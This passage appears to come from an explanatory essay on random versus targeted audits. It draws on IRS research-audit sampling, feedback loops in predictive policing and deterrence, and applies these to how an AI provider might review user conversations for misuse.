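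### When random audits shrink

The IRS has since cut its research sample and given AI a larger role in choosing it. GAO's *Tax Gap*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, puts the sample at about 4,000 returns for tax year 2017 and 1,500 for 2020. For 2021, the IRS again selected 4,000. It drew 1,500 at random from groups based partly on how much each return might reveal about new kinds of evasion, so every return had some chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because they seemed likely to produce a large tax change.

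This design resembles a random sample paired with a targeted one, but the random part is small. The research sample used to include more than 2,500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500 a year. A sample one-fifth the size would have a margin of error more than twice as wide for that group. IRS officials told GAO that smaller samples would also make the overall tax gap estimate less certain, and that they were exploring ways to add data from operational audits.

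The IRS also changed its method before it knew whether the new one was better. For tax year 2019, it selected 4,000 returns the old way and 4,000 with AI, which allowed a direct comparison, but it then dropped the old method before the results were complete. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the agency's inspector general, TIGTA, found a similar gap in ordinary audits, where the IRS had no process for testing whether its AI models chose returns better than earlier methods did.

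Staff cuts at the IRS could leave it with too few audits to learn from. NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that partnership audits fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025, and that the head of the IRS defended its record by saying technology helps it target audits more efficiently. But targeting depends on audit results, and IRS officials said in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that fewer audits might leave too little data to train new models reliably, or to retrain existing ones when a new tax law changes how people evade tax. An AI provider would face the same problem if it cut human review because its classifiers seemed to be working well.

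### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Without random checks, a system can also reinforce its own mistakes. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed how this can happen when police patrol the places where they have previously found crime.

Their simplest model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each area. Every day, the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn, which makes future visits to the area more likely.

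If crime is equally common in both areas, the officer never learns this. The share of visits to each area settles at a random level, and the starting balls determine how likely each level is. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the officer discovers crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of visits to B approaches 100%, even though B has only slightly more crime.

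Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in the 10% and 11% example, then by Ensign and colleagues' formula the officer goes to B about 53.6% of the time, close to the correct 52.4%. The distortion grows as crime rates diverge or as the system relies more on crimes that officers discover.

The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial system that predicts crime from past incidents, using data from Oakland. Its predictions fluctuated widely and did not settle at the correct rates. The researchers then changed only the data it received. If the police visit an area 90% of the time, the corrected system discards 90% of the crimes the police discover there. After this change, the predictions stayed around the correct rates.

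This evidence all comes from models and simulations, and real systems vary. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) points out that current systems use several types of data, not just arrests. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated 300 days in Baltimore and found feedback loops in both predictive policing and the older practice of patrolling crime hot spots. Predictive policing amplified bias faster but was fairer and more accurate on average. When the simulation used all crime records, both methods mostly concentrated police in White neighbourhoods, contrary to what critics usually expect.

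An AI provider could create the same loop. Suppose its reviewers find several fraudsters in one country, so it raises the risk score of every account there. Reviewers then read more conversations from that country and find more fraud, which seems to justify the higher score. The provider can avoid the simplest form of this mistake by comparing countries by the share of reviewed conversations that contain misuse, rather than by the number of cases found.

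Rates don't help with groups that reviewers never examine, because the provider has no labels for them. User reports and outside tips can supply some of the missing information, as residents' reports do for the police. But nobody is likely to report a conversation between only a misuser and the model, so an AI provider needs random review more than a police force does.

### Deterrence

Random audits might also deter offences, since people may behave better if they know anyone can be checked. TIGTA notes that IRS policy makes voluntary compliance the main objective of selecting returns and requires enough audits in every class of taxpayer. A tax agency can therefore justify auditing people with low risk scores even if those audits raise little money.

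Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that an audit that finds nothing can make a taxpayer less compliant afterwards, perhaps because the audit seems unfair. Their comparison of selection methods leaves out any effect of audits on evasion, so it can't show whether random audits prevent more evasion than targeted ones.

Deterrence depends on the chance of detection and on what the offender loses if caught. A tax evader may have to pay the missing tax plus a penalty and can't easily get a new identity, while someone who misuses an AI model may lose only an account. At the imaginary provider, uniform sampling has a 4.9% chance of catching a typical misuser in a given week. If replacing the account costs $20, the expected loss is about $1 a week, which would deter hardly anyone who makes money from misuse.

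The same 4.9% could deter a company whose business depends on its account. If losing access would cost it $100,000, its expected loss from tolerating misuse is about $4,900 a week, so it has good reason to police its own users. Random review could also deter security researchers with vetted access, resellers with legitimate customers, and people who have verified their identity and can't easily do so again. It could deter others if the provider reported serious offences to the police, since a new account doesn't protect anyone from prosecution.

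For checks to deter misuse, users also have to know about them. A taxpayer notices an audit, but someone whose conversation is randomly sampled usually doesn't know it. This spares innocent users irritation but gives misusers no warning, so a provider that wants to deter them would have to publish how often it reviews conversations and what happens to the misusers it catches. It can publish the rate of random review without helping misusers much, but publishing the signs that raise a risk score would help them avoid those signs.
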